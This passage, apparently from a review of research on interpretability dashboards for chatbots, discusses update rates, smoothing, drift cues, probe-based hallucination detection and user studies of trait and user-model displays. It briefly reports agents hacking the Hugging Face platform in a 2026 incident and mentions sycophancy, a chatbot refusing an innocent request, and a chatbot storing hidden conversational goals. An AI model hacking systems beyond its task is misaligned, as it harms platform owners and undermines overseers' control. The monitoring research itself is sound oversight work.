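The 2025 MIT interface partly departs from this advice. Before designing a chatbot for emotional support, participants chose an avatar to represent it, and the sunburst appeared around that avatar. The avatar didn't change with the scores, so the interface avoids the worst problem, a face whose expression changes to match a reading. But it presents the scores as a character's personality, which may encourage people to think of "empathetic" as a feeling. The study didn't include a sunburst without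 an avatar, so it can't show whether the avatar contributed to the increase in trust.

Avoiding human-like words is harder. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that strictly mechanical language could be confusing and cumbersome because talking to a chatbot is so much like talking to a person. Labels such as "honest" and "empathetic" are easy to understand, but they describe a character rather than the chatbot's replies. If tests of the replies supported them, "warm wording" would be more accurate than "empathetic", and "rarely flatters" more accurate than "honest".

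## How often the display updates and how it marks change

A reading can be accurate and clearly drawn but out of date. Suppose a child and his mother share a laptop, and the panel still shows "child" after the mother has started typing. Either the chatbot hasn't registered the change or the software hasn't taken a new reading. Frequent updates rule out a stale panel, but they cost more and make the display flicker more. A designer can choose from four rates:

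| Rate | What the software reads | When the user sees it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | The last token of the system prompt | Before the conversation | Anything that changes during the conversation |
| Every turn | The last token of the user's message | While waiting for the reply | Changes partway through the reply |
| Every token | Each token of the reply | As the text appears | Facts that the reply leaves out |
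| On request | Whatever the user asks about | After clicking a button | Changes the user has no reason to suspect |

### Before the conversation, or on request

The 2025 MIT interface takes a reading only when the user asks for one. Participants wrote a system prompt, clicked a "Check Persona" button and saw the sunburst chart before they started chatting. If they changed the prompt, they had to generate a new chart. The interface reads the system prompt's last token, so it doesn't need any replies from the chatbot. Karny and colleagues point out that judging a chatbot by its replies slows design work, because every version of the prompt needs a test conversation.

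A reading computed from the system prompt can quickly become wrong once the conversation starts. In the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues gave one group a sunburst chart that they computed from the system prompt and never updated. One participant's chart showed a mildly empathetic chatbot throughout, with an empathy score of 0.08. But when the participant changed the subject to personal finance, the chatbot's current score fell to −0.65, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns.

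A button that lets users take a new reading at any time would fix this, but only for those who think to click it. Someone who doesn't suspect that the chatbot has misjudged their age won't check what age it assumes. Readings on request are better suited to information that is sensitive or slow to compute, such as an estimate of the user's education or a decoder's answer to an unusual question.

### Every turn

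The 2026 MIT interface updates every turn by reading the network's activations at the last token of the user's newest message. When the network processes this token, it can draw on the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the rest of the message. Karny and colleagues considered averaging the activations over the whole conversation, but an average would not weight the parts of the conversation the way the network does. If someone typed a 20-token insult after 2,000 tokens about recipes, the insult would make up only 1% of the average, even though the chatbot was about to respond to it.

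The other reason is that the panel can update while the user waits for the reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes software that uses trait vectors in the same way, to detect and flag a change of character before the model starts responding. The software could also hold back the reply if the toxicity score were very high.

A forecast can be wrong because chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so the same activations can lead to different replies. A long reply can also change tone halfway through. Software could take a second reading from the finished reply and correct any error in the panel.

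Updating once per turn would also be too slow for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of steps between two messages from its user. A dashboard for agents would need a new reading at every step. Karny and colleagues suggest that a future version of the dashboard could monitor agents on long tasks, and mention the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Every token

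In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) read the network at every token of the reply to detect made-up names, dates and citations as the chatbot writes them. To get training labels, they had Claude search the web for the entities in thousands of long answers and mark those it couldn't support. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from each token's activations. Their illustration highlights suspicious words in yellow, with a stronger yellow for a higher score.

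They chose to score entities rather than whole claims partly for faster updates, since software can score a name as soon as it appears but can't check a claim until the sentence is finished. Scoring entities misses errors that wrongly link real ones, such as crediting a real paper to a real scientist who didn't write it.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe gave a made-up entity a higher score than a real one 87% of the time. Semantic entropy, a slower method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers, did so 71% of the time. The best probe, trained together with small additions to the network called LoRA adapters, reached 90%. Unlike a linear probe alone, these adapters change the network, so they can alter its replies.

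Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that even the best version isn't ready for the public. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities, it catches about 72% of the made-up ones. In an answer with 50 entities, five of them made up, the display would flag an average of 3.6 made-up entities and 4.5 real ones, so fewer than half of its highlights would be right. The labels are imperfect too. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities.

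The comparison with the MIT hallucination score shows that the best update rate depends on the variable. A reading from the end of the system prompt may show that a chatbot is prone to making things up, but it can't show which date in a later answer is false. A sycophancy gauge that updated at every token would change too fast to read. Token-level readings work better as highlights, which stay next to the words they describe.

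### How fast the user model changes

A small experiment with Llama-3.2-3B used age probes trained on TalkTuner's synthetic conversations to test how quickly the inferred age changes when one user takes over from another. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new conversations with five user messages each, the first two from someone in one age group and the last three from someone in another. In some conversations the change was explicit, as when a child asked about dinosaurs, then said his mother was taking over, and she asked for activities for a six-year-old. In others, a child asked for a story and then, without explanation, an adult asked for a memo about project deadlines.

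When a change of user was announced in the conversation, the age reading switched almost at once. Otherwise it took about one turn, with averages from zero to two turns depending on the new user's age group. Updating the display every turn therefore seems frequent enough for age. It could also help during the delay, because a mother who took over from her child and still saw "child" after her first message could tell the chatbot who she was.

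The experiment measured only the probe's output, so the chatbot's replies may have adapted sooner or later than the reading suggests. The probe could also have responded to the change of subject from dinosaurs to deadlines. It registered switches to an adolescent immediately in both conditions, perhaps partly because a mixture of a child's and an adult's messages can look like an adolescent's. In one conversation where an adult replaced a child without warning, the probe still read "adolescent" at the adult's second message.

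The chatbot's traits can also change in a single turn. In Karny and colleagues' simulated conversations, one message changed the scores by 0.23 on average for the ordinary assistant and by 0.25 for the chatbot willing to role-play. A panel that updated only every five turns could miss a trait that changed and then changed back between updates.

### Smoothing

If a reading jumps around, a designer can smooth it by combining each new score with the previous displayed value:

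m_t = αs_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1)

Here, s_t is the score at turn t, m_t is the value on the display, and α is the weight of the new score, between 0 and 1. The display starts at the first score. With α = 0.5, a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 looks like this:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Displayed value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

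Smoothing reduces flicker. If the score kept alternating between 0.2 and 0.8, the display would eventually alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. But smoothing delays warnings. If a toxicity warning comes on at 0.70, the unsmoothed score triggers it at turn 3 and the smoothed one at turn 5, after the user has received two more toxic replies. With α = 0.2, the score would have to stay at 0.8 for nine turns before the warning came on. And if the score fell back to 0.2 at turn 4, the warning wouldn't come on at all with α = 0.5, because the display would never go above 0.50.

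Smoothing can also misrepresent the network. Suppose the probe for "child" gives 90% before the mother takes over and 10% from her first message on. With α = 0.5, the panel would show 50% and then 30% for her first two messages, suggesting that the chatbot's model of the user's age was uncertain when it had already changed. Viégas and Wattenberg's argument for showing unstable models applies here, because the user needs to see the sudden change.

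If the flicker comes from the probe and not the network, a better remedy is to average several readings from the same turn, for example from probes trained on different samples of conversations. This reduces random errors without making the display depend on earlier turns.

A warning shouldn't use the smoothed value, but it could use one that rises immediately and falls gradually, as the readings on many sound-level meters do. Scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 would then appear as 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35, so a brief spike would stay visible for a few turns. Obeso and colleagues handle a similar problem by giving each entity the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong, and an average over the whole phrase could hide the error.

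### The drift panel and its cues

The 2026 MIT interface shows change in a drift panel below the sunburst. The panel plots the history of one trait at a time. Each turn is a dot on a horizontal scale between opposite labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". New turns appear at the bottom, and a line joins each dot to the previous one. The user can see whether the trait is moving steadily in one direction, going back and forth, or jumping at a particular turn. Karny and colleagues added the panel because they decided that one chart couldn't show both the history and a quick overview, since a snapshot omits earlier turns and a chart of six histories is hard to take in at a glance.

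Clicking a trait in the sunburst brings up its history. Clicking an earlier turn in the drift panel restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the matching message. Someone who notices that the chatbot became more romantic can find what they wrote just before, such as "I have been feeling lonely recently". This shows when the change happened, but it doesn't prove that the message alone caused it, because the network also processes everything that came before. Rerunning the conversation without the message would test that.

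Because the sunburst, the drift panel and the chat all change at once, users can easily miss a large shift. After each turn, the interface therefore finds the trait whose score has changed most and marks it in five ways:

- The drift panel switches to that trait.
- A line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appears under the user's message.
- The border of the message pulses lightly.
- The newest dot in the drift panel pulses.
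- The outline of the trait's wedge in the sunburst pulses.

Cues that mark changes of any size can mark noise. Suppose the chatbot's traits are steady and each score varies only at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the six changes from one turn to the next will typically be about 0.11, and the interface will label it a "swing". A minimum of 0.20 would cut these false labels to about 3% of turns. It would also hide some real changes, since the messages in the simulations moved the scores by only 0.23 to 0.25 on average.

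Users would probably learn to ignore cues that appear every turn. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded less often to alarms that were less often genuine. The MIT study doesn't show whether this happens with the drift cues, because its conversations lasted ten minutes and the researchers told participants to pay attention to changes in the chatbot's personality. The updating version helped people judge the chatbot, but Karny and colleagues tested the sunburst, drift panel and cues together, so the cues may have contributed nothing.

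The cues are also the same for every trait. A rise in sophistication produces the same pulsing as an equal rise in toxicity, and if a user has opened the history of sycophancy, the panel switches away from it when another trait changes more. A better design would let users pin a trait and would set a lower minimum change for harmful ones. It could also catch slow changes by comparing each score with its value at the start of the conversation.

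Viégas and Wattenberg's 2023 mock-up marks change with a single cue, turning the relevant line of the panel orange when the chatbot switches from factual information to something more like fiction. Users can ignore one cue more easily than five, but they have more reason to look if it appears only for large changes.

### When people want to be told

A survey about system prompts gives some indirect evidence on timing. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people whether and when they would want to see the instructions behind a chatbot. Participants saw simple mock-ups of a chat interface at eight stages of use:

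- first use
- the start of a session
- the start of a new chat
- a switch to another model
- a moment when the system prompt affects the chatbot's behavior
- during the chat
- in the settings, whenever the user looks
- after a system update

Participants could choose any number of stages and chose 3.44 on average. The most popular were first use (59.8%), system updates (54.6%) and the settings (54.6%). The preferred amount of detail depended on the stage. For the settings, 47.2% of the choices were for the complete prompt, while for a new chat 39.3% were for a summary.

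The preference for seeing system prompts on several occasions probably carries over to dashboards, but the percentages may not. A system prompt usually stays the same during a conversation, so first use and updates are natural times to show it. The chatbot's user model doesn't exist until the user has written something, and its trait scores can change with every message. Neumann and colleagues also asked about instructions written by a company, which are less personal than a guess about the user's education.

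One participant wanted to see the prompt when the chatbot gave legal, medical or financial guidance, and another saw little need for it in routine conversations. A third became curious when a chatbot refused an innocent request. These answers suggest that a dashboard panel could stay closed for routine requests such as recipes and open when the stakes are high or the chatbot refuses.

The same score may mean something different after the chatbot's underlying language model is updated, so the dashboard should show users when the scale has changed.

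### Computing cost and access

Once the software has the activations, calculating a trait score takes almost no extra computation. Each token in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so six scores take about 25,000 multiplications, while the network needs roughly 8 billion to process the token. Obeso and colleagues also describe the extra computation for running their probes at every token as negligible.

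TalkTuner's method takes more computation because the network has to process an extra sentence for each attribute. Four sentences add roughly 40 tokens, which is acceptable once per turn, but updating at every token of a 300-token reply would add about 12,000. A practical dashboard could update trait scores every turn and run a decoder, which takes even more computation, only when the user asks a question.

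Access to the activations is a bigger obstacle. The prototypes avoid it by running on open models. For other chatbots, providers would have to do what the 2023 essay proposes and return internal data through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a chatbot.

Viégas and Wattenberg leave open whether the dashboard's data should arrive in a separate stream or as markup inside the text. Markup would keep each reading next to the words it describes, which suits highlights in the text. A separate stream suits gauges and makes it easier to keep the readings out of the text that the network processes at the next turn.

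Providers would also have to choose between sending raw activations and sending finished readings. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces about 8 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so a 500-token reply would come with 4 megabytes of activations for about 2 kilobytes of text. Finished readings are tiny, but outside developers couldn't check them or build their own. A provider could instead accept a trait vector from developers and return only the score, but developers would still need activations from that model to find the vector.

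Some commercial APIs have long been able to return the probabilities of a model's possible next words. These probabilities measure the model's certainty about its next word, but don't show its estimate of the user's age. Neuronpedia's demonstration and Guide Labs' product, both available by late 2026, don't give outside developers the activations of another company's chatbot.

Developers can produce some readings without access to the chatbot's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could detect made-up entities in text written by another, usually with only slightly lower accuracy. A developer could therefore run a commercial chatbot's replies through an open model and highlight the names the probe flags, though they would have to run the open model as well. This works because whether a name is made up doesn't depend on which model reads the text. It wouldn't work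 for the chatbot's model of the user, because the open model's activations would show what age the open model assumes, and the commercial chatbot may assume a different one.

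## What user studies found

Three studies have tested these displays with users, and participants in all three mostly liked them. It is less clear that the displays helped anyone understand a chatbot or make better choices. The largest study found that people with a display rated the chatbot's traits somewhat more accurately, but accuracy meant agreement with the scores the display showed.

### Who took part and what they did

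| | TalkTuner, 2024 | MIT, 2025 | MIT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 80 | 246 |
| Chatbot | LLaMa2Chat-13B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Task | Get advice on an outfit, a trip and exercise | Design a chatbot for emotional support | Predict and rate a chatbot's traits |
| Comparison | Each person used three interfaces | Chart or no chart | No chart, static chart or updating chart |
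| Main results | Interviews and a questionnaire | Trust, prompt revisions, final chatbots | Gap between ratings and trait scores |

Chen and colleagues gave each participant a plain chatbot, the chatbot with the dashboard, and the chatbot with the dashboard and its controls. Participants thought aloud as they worked. The researchers randomized which task went with which interface, but they don't report randomizing the order of the interfaces. If everyone started with the plain chatbot, practice and novelty could explain part of their preference for the dashboard.

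Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and ten had a master's degree or a doctorate. Chen and colleagues call TalkTuner a design probe, meaning a working prototype built to draw out reactions and ideas. If five people in such a study make the same comment, we can conclude that some users react that way, but not that a quarter of all users would.

The MIT studies recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In the 2025 study, Karny and colleagues asked participants to write a system prompt for a chatbot that offers support in difficult times. Participants predicted the chatbot's traits and then had ten minutes to talk to it. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw the sunburst chart and the other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. Both groups could revise their prompts.

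The 2026 study had two sessions. In the first, no one had a chart, so Karny and colleagues could measure how well people judged a chatbot unaided. In the second, 81 people still had no chart, 85 had a static chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 had the updating chart with the drift panel and its cues. In each session, participants read the chatbot's system prompt, predicted six traits, talked to the chatbot for ten minutes, and then rated the same traits. Each participant talked to an ordinary assistant in one session and, in the other, to a chatbot instructed to be bold and willing to role-play.

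### How people felt about being modeled

TalkTuner's participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than the one without it. Eight were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. One said, "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you."

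Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and six said the user model could be uncomfortable to see, particularly when it was wrong. Seven worried about privacy. One of the others argued instead that without the dashboard, people wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred about them. Both reactions make sense, because the dashboard reveals inferences that users might object to but would otherwise never discover.

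Six participants thought the user model resembled the way people form impressions of each other in conversation, and one of them found this reassuring. The comparison could mislead people, because a probe's reading comes with no explanation, whereas a person can usually explain their impression of someone and notice when it no longer fits.

The panel's mistakes sometimes matched gender stereotypes. Six women exchanged more than four turns with the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues found that the panel had labelled three of them male. One had asked for camping ideas, another had said she didn't own any dresses, and the third had said she enjoyed outdoor activities. A woman in the study said she felt a little offended at not being understood. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a stereotyped error can hurt more than a random one.

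The questions may have encouraged favorable answers. In the interview, Chen and colleagues asked whether it would be better not to know that chatbots might have a model of you, and few people would say yes. The team that built the dashboard also conducted the interviews and analyzed the answers.

In the 2025 MIT study, people who saw the sunburst chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. But they behaved almost the same as the group without a chart. Their behavior is better evidence of whether the chart worked than their ratings, which only show that they liked it.

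### Biases that people found with the controls

TalkTuner's controls let participants see how the chatbot would answer someone else, and nearly half found biased responses this way. The man who had received suggestions for dresses also asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot planned only eight days. Chen and colleagues hadn't anticipated this kind of bias, so they probably wouldn't have included it in a list of test questions.

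One participant said that changing the education level or socioeconomic status made the answer much shorter. Three participants got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers as "male" said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Another woman asked the chatbot why it hadn't recommended hiking when she said she was a girl.

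This may be the best evidence that a dashboard with controls can show users what the chatbot would tell someone else, which an ordinary chat can't. Participants found these differences in a single session, without training in testing language models for bias.

However, each example compares only two answers, and a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give the same person two different itineraries. To check whether the difference is due to chance, a researcher could generate twenty itineraries at each setting and compare the lengths of the trips. As with the flights to Hawaii, changing the setting by hand doesn't show how often real users with little money get a worse answer.

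Participants didn't want to remove every stereotype. The man who got dresses would have been happy with conventional suggestions for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that such users may need to understand and control the chatbot's behavior more than they need automatic removal of all bias. Five participants also said they preferred the controls to typing instructions, and one of them felt strongly about not having to write out personal details repeatedly.

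### How well people judge a chatbot without a display

The case for displaying the system model depends partly on whether people misjudge chatbots without a display. In 2025, Karny and colleagues had all 80 participants predict their chatbot's traits before anyone saw a chart. They compared the predictions with the trait scores for 15 labels, leaving out "toxic", which never scored above zero. The average prediction differed significantly from the average score for 11 of the 15.

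Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, truthful, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. In *3 Questions* (2026), an MIT Media Lab interview about the study, Pat Pataranutaporn says people have a blind spot when they design personalized AI.

The 11 labels come from only eight traits, because each label has an opposite and three pairs of opposites appear among the 11. A participant who expects a chatbot to be funnier than it is also expects it to be less serious than it is, so opposite labels record the same mistake. The result for "truthful" relies on the hallucination score, which performed poorly in validation.

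A more serious problem is that the predictions and the scores may use different scales. The scores are relative to synthetic extremes that the participants had never seen. Suppose a participant predicts that a chatbot will be 8 out of 10 for empathy, which converts to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its score is 0.4. The participant may have expected the chatbot they got but used a different standard for "very empathetic".

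The correlations support this explanation. Predictions rose with the scores for all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Participants who expected a warmer chatbot generally got one that scored higher. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than they were, and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests. The result therefore shows that people couldn't guess the numbers on the chart, but it doesn't establish that they couldn't foresee how their chatbots would behave.

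The 2026 study measures each person's rating error with this formula:

error = √[(1/6) × Σ (r_t − s_t)²]

Here, r_t is the person's rating of trait t, converted from a scale of −10 to +10 to one of −1 to 1, and s_t is the trait score. The formula squares the gap between them for each of the six traits, averages the squares and takes the square root. For example, if someone rates empathy 0.6 when the score is −0.4, and is off by 0.2 on each of the other five traits, the error is √[(1.00 + 5 × 0.04)/6], or about 0.45. This is higher than the plain average of the gaps, 0.33, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

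In the first session, when no one had a chart, the average prediction error was 0.57 for the ordinary assistant and 0.63 for the role-play chatbot. After ten minutes of conversation, it rose to 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average scores over the conversation, or 6 or 7 points on the original scale.

Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies doesn't help people judge its underlying behavior accurately. But the replies are the most direct evidence of how the chatbot behaves. If people's ratings move away from the trait scores after they see the replies, the scores may not measure what people mean by "empathetic" or "honest".

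Someone who left every slider at zero, without judging the chatbot at all, would have an error equal to the typical size of the scores. If that size was about 0.5, close to the average empathy scores in some conversations Karny and colleagues describe, that person would have been more accurate than the average participant.

### How much the displays improved the ratings

In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one. The researchers report each difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A negative value means a smaller error.

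| What the error compares | d, either chart against no chart |
|---|---|
| Prediction before the chat, with the initial scores | −0.49 |
| Rating after the chat, with the initial scores | −0.34 |
| Rating after the chat, with the scores at the last turn | −0.35 |
| Rating after the chat, with the average scores | −0.36 |

Karny and colleagues treat the last row as their main result. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a chart has a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

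The first session's results imply that the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the scale from −10 to +10, so a d of −0.36 is a reduction of about 0.6 points. If unaided people were still off by 6 or 7 points in the second session, people with a chart were off by around 6. The improvement was statistically significant (p = .008), but most of the disagreement remained.

People who saw the updating chart had smaller errors on the main measure than people who saw the static one (d = −0.32, p = .037). The difference was about half a point on the rating scale, or a 59% chance that someone with the updating chart has a smaller error than someone with the static one. The two charts didn't differ significantly when Karny and colleagues compared people's ratings with the initial scores or the last-turn scores.

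The researchers asked participants to rate the chatbot after observing the whole conversation, so the average is a reasonable main measure. But they didn't preregister the study (publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data). The advantage of updating depends on one of three ways of scoring the ratings, so a preregistered replication would make it much more convincing.

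A chart helped mainly in conversations with the role-play chatbot. Karny and colleagues suggest that this chatbot's behavior is more variable and therefore harder to judge. In their simulations, though, a single message moved its scores only slightly more than it moved the assistant's, and that difference seems too small to explain the result. The role-play prompt may also have been harder to interpret, since "bold" and "independent" don't indicate whether a chatbot will be kind.

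### Understanding the chatbot or reading the chart

Karny and colleagues scored participants' predictions against the numbers on a sunburst chart. Participants who were given the chart saw it next to the rating form as they made their predictions, so they could improve their scores by copying its numbers. The researchers accept that this prediction task, which produced the largest effect in the study, mainly tests whether people understood the chart.

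The researchers argue that copying the chart can't explain why the later ratings improved. The chart showed one turn at a time, but participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they had to combine what they saw into an overall impression. The size of the remaining errors gives this argument some support. If participants had simply copied the chart at the last turn, their ratings would have matched that turn's scores almost exactly, but the ratings differed by more than that.

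But participants could have combined several readings of the chart without noticing anything about the replies. For example, they could have remembered that the empathy wedge was usually short and rated empathy low. The chart may also have still been visible beside the rating form, which opened in the chat area.

Participants' comments suggest that some used the chart this way. One participant, who asked about national politics and retirement savings, watched the scores swing with each question and compared the percentages. They had expected the chatbot to be empathetic (+0.4) but finally rated it −0.4, close to its average score of −0.46. Another participant, who had the static chart, said they used it to guide their ratings. But their final ratings barely differed from their predictions, and they rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic although its current scores pointed strongly toward "honest".

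One participant found the chatbot kind even though its empathy scores stayed negative. They had the updating chart but rejected it, saying they could tell from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. By the study's measure, their ratings were among the least accurate, but that measure compares ratings with those same scores, so it can't show whether the person or the scores were wrong.

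To get a measure independent of the trait scores, researchers could ask people who have seen neither the chart nor the scores to read the transcripts and rate the chatbot's traits. If participants with a chart agreed with these raters more often than participants without one, the chart would have helped them judge the replies. The raters couldn't detect sycophancy that leaves no trace in the text, so researchers would need another test for that, such as whether participants notice when the chatbot has left out a fact they would dislike.

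Researchers could run a stronger test by stopping the conversation, showing people two possible replies to the next message and asking which one the chatbot will give. They could also remove the chart for a third session. People who had learned how the chatbot responds to different messages should keep their advantage in predicting its replies, while those who had relied on the chart should lose it.

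Showing some participants a false chart, with scores from another person's conversation, would separate the two explanations most directly. The researchers would explain the deception afterward. If these participants' ratings moved toward the false scores as much as other participants' ratings moved toward the true ones, the improvement in the 2026 study probably came from reading the chart.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) did use an independent test in *PatchLens*, but they studied a teaching tool rather than a chatbot dashboard. The tool shows users the words that the logit lens decodes at each layer, and lets them drag an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. In one example, an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the predicted location of the Colosseum from Rome to Paris.

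Thirty-two people with no formal background in AI used PatchLens, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model works. Both groups then took the same 13-question test on how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for the PatchLens group to 0.34 more. The study therefore doesn't establish that PatchLens teaches less, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

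The groups gave similar ratings of their own understanding, 3.45 out of 5 with PatchLens and 3.30 with Transformer Explainer. If Lincroft and colleagues had relied on these ratings, PatchLens would have looked slightly better. No one took the test before using a tool, and no group went without one, so the study can't show how much either group learned. It does show why a dashboard study shouldn't treat users' ratings of their own understanding as evidence that they understand.

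PatchLens had a clearer effect on what people tried. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens came with a tutorial that encouraged people to try their own prompts, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that people without technical training will experiment with a network's internal state if the controls are simple enough, as they did with TalkTuner.

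### Trust, confidence and choices

In the 2025 study, the final chatbots people designed had similar scores on every trait whether or not they saw the chart. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the chart and 1.58 without it, sent similar numbers of messages, and were about equally satisfied with the result (6.21 and 5.97 out of 7). Pataranutaporn says in the interview with MIT Media Lab that "transparency alone is not enough."

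Karny and colleagues offer several explanations. A supportive chatbot may have been too easy to design, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable one. One session may not have been long enough for people to learn how prompts affect the scores. People may also need a reminder to stop and think about what the chart implies. The procedure may have discouraged changes, because revising the prompt erased the conversation, and people with the chart also had to generate a new one. One participant who did revise the prompt found small adjustments difficult because a new prompt changed the character more than they had expected.

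People with the chart nevertheless reported about half a point more trust in their chatbot afterward than people without it (d = 0.46, p = .042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The chart group had reported slightly more trust at the start, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons. Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time, though the exact figure doesn't apply here because these comparisons overlap.

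Even if the chart did increase trust, the increase is hard to see as a benefit. Both groups ended up with similar chatbots, so people with the chart had no better reason to trust theirs. More trust would help someone who was wrongly ignoring good advice, but it would harm someone who was accepting bad advice. The study can't distinguish these cases because, like the other two dashboard studies, it didn't measure reliance, meaning whether people act on what the chatbot tells them.

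Ten of the 19 participants in the TalkTuner study linked their trust in the system to whether its model of the user was correct. Trust often fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers.

The 2026 study points in the opposite direction from the 2025 one. People without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot (+0.41 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (+0.27). People with a chart showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts tempered overconfidence, because the group without one grew more confident but no more accurate.

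That would be a useful effect, since people who know they may be wrong are more likely to check an answer. However, a significant increase in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. If confidence had risen by 0.41 in one group and 0.25 in the other, only the first increase might have been significant. Comparing the changes directly would be more informative. The result also depends on the trait scores, which the study uses to decide whether people's confidence was justified.

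A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before building PatchLens is another reason to expect less confidence. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on an open model, and those whose confidence fell had been the most confident beforehand. One wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work." Lincroft and colleagues see the drop as a correction rather than a loss, since the same students were making competent observations.

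To better test whether a display improves choices, researchers could give participants a support chatbot whose prompt makes it flatter users and have them try to fix it with or without a chart. The researchers could then check the revised chatbot's replies as well as its trait scores. They could also have the chatbot give both good and bad advice and record which advice people accept. A helpful display would lead people to reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good.

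The comparison group should also see something that seems as technical as the dashboard. *Watching AI Think* (2026) varied both whether people saw a chatbot's written "thinking" and what that text contained. It used text rather than readings from activations, but a dashboard study could use the same approach to separate the effect of accurate readings from the effect of seeing an impressive panel.

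### Small models and short sessions

The models in the three dashboard studies have between 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Many people use much more capable chatbots, and the results may not apply to those. A newer model might not shorten a trip to the Maldives, or it might do so in a way that is harder for users to notice. Better models may also have more consistent traits, which would leave fewer changes for an updating chart to show.

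Participants in the 2025 study complained that ten minutes was too short to test and refine a chatbot. Emotional dependence and harmful agreement can develop over weeks. Karny and colleagues expect a display might help more over such periods. But people might also get used to it and stop looking, especially without instructions like those in 2026, which told them to watch the chatbot's personality.

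The studies also left out some of the people a dashboard is supposed to protect. All participants were adults, and no study focused on people in a mental health crisis. Karny and colleagues recommend testing displays with adolescents and people with mental health problems, because a safety feature that works for the average user may not work for them. A teenager attached to a companion chatbot might take a high "romantic" score as a sign of affection instead of a warning.

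No participant used a dashboard in daily life, but *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) shows that longer studies are possible. Its participants talked to a chatbot called Day for a month before the researchers revealed the profile, memories and conversational goals it had stored about them. Those were text records, not readings from activations. A dashboard study of the same length could record how often people still look at the panel after the first week and whether they check it before acting on important advice.
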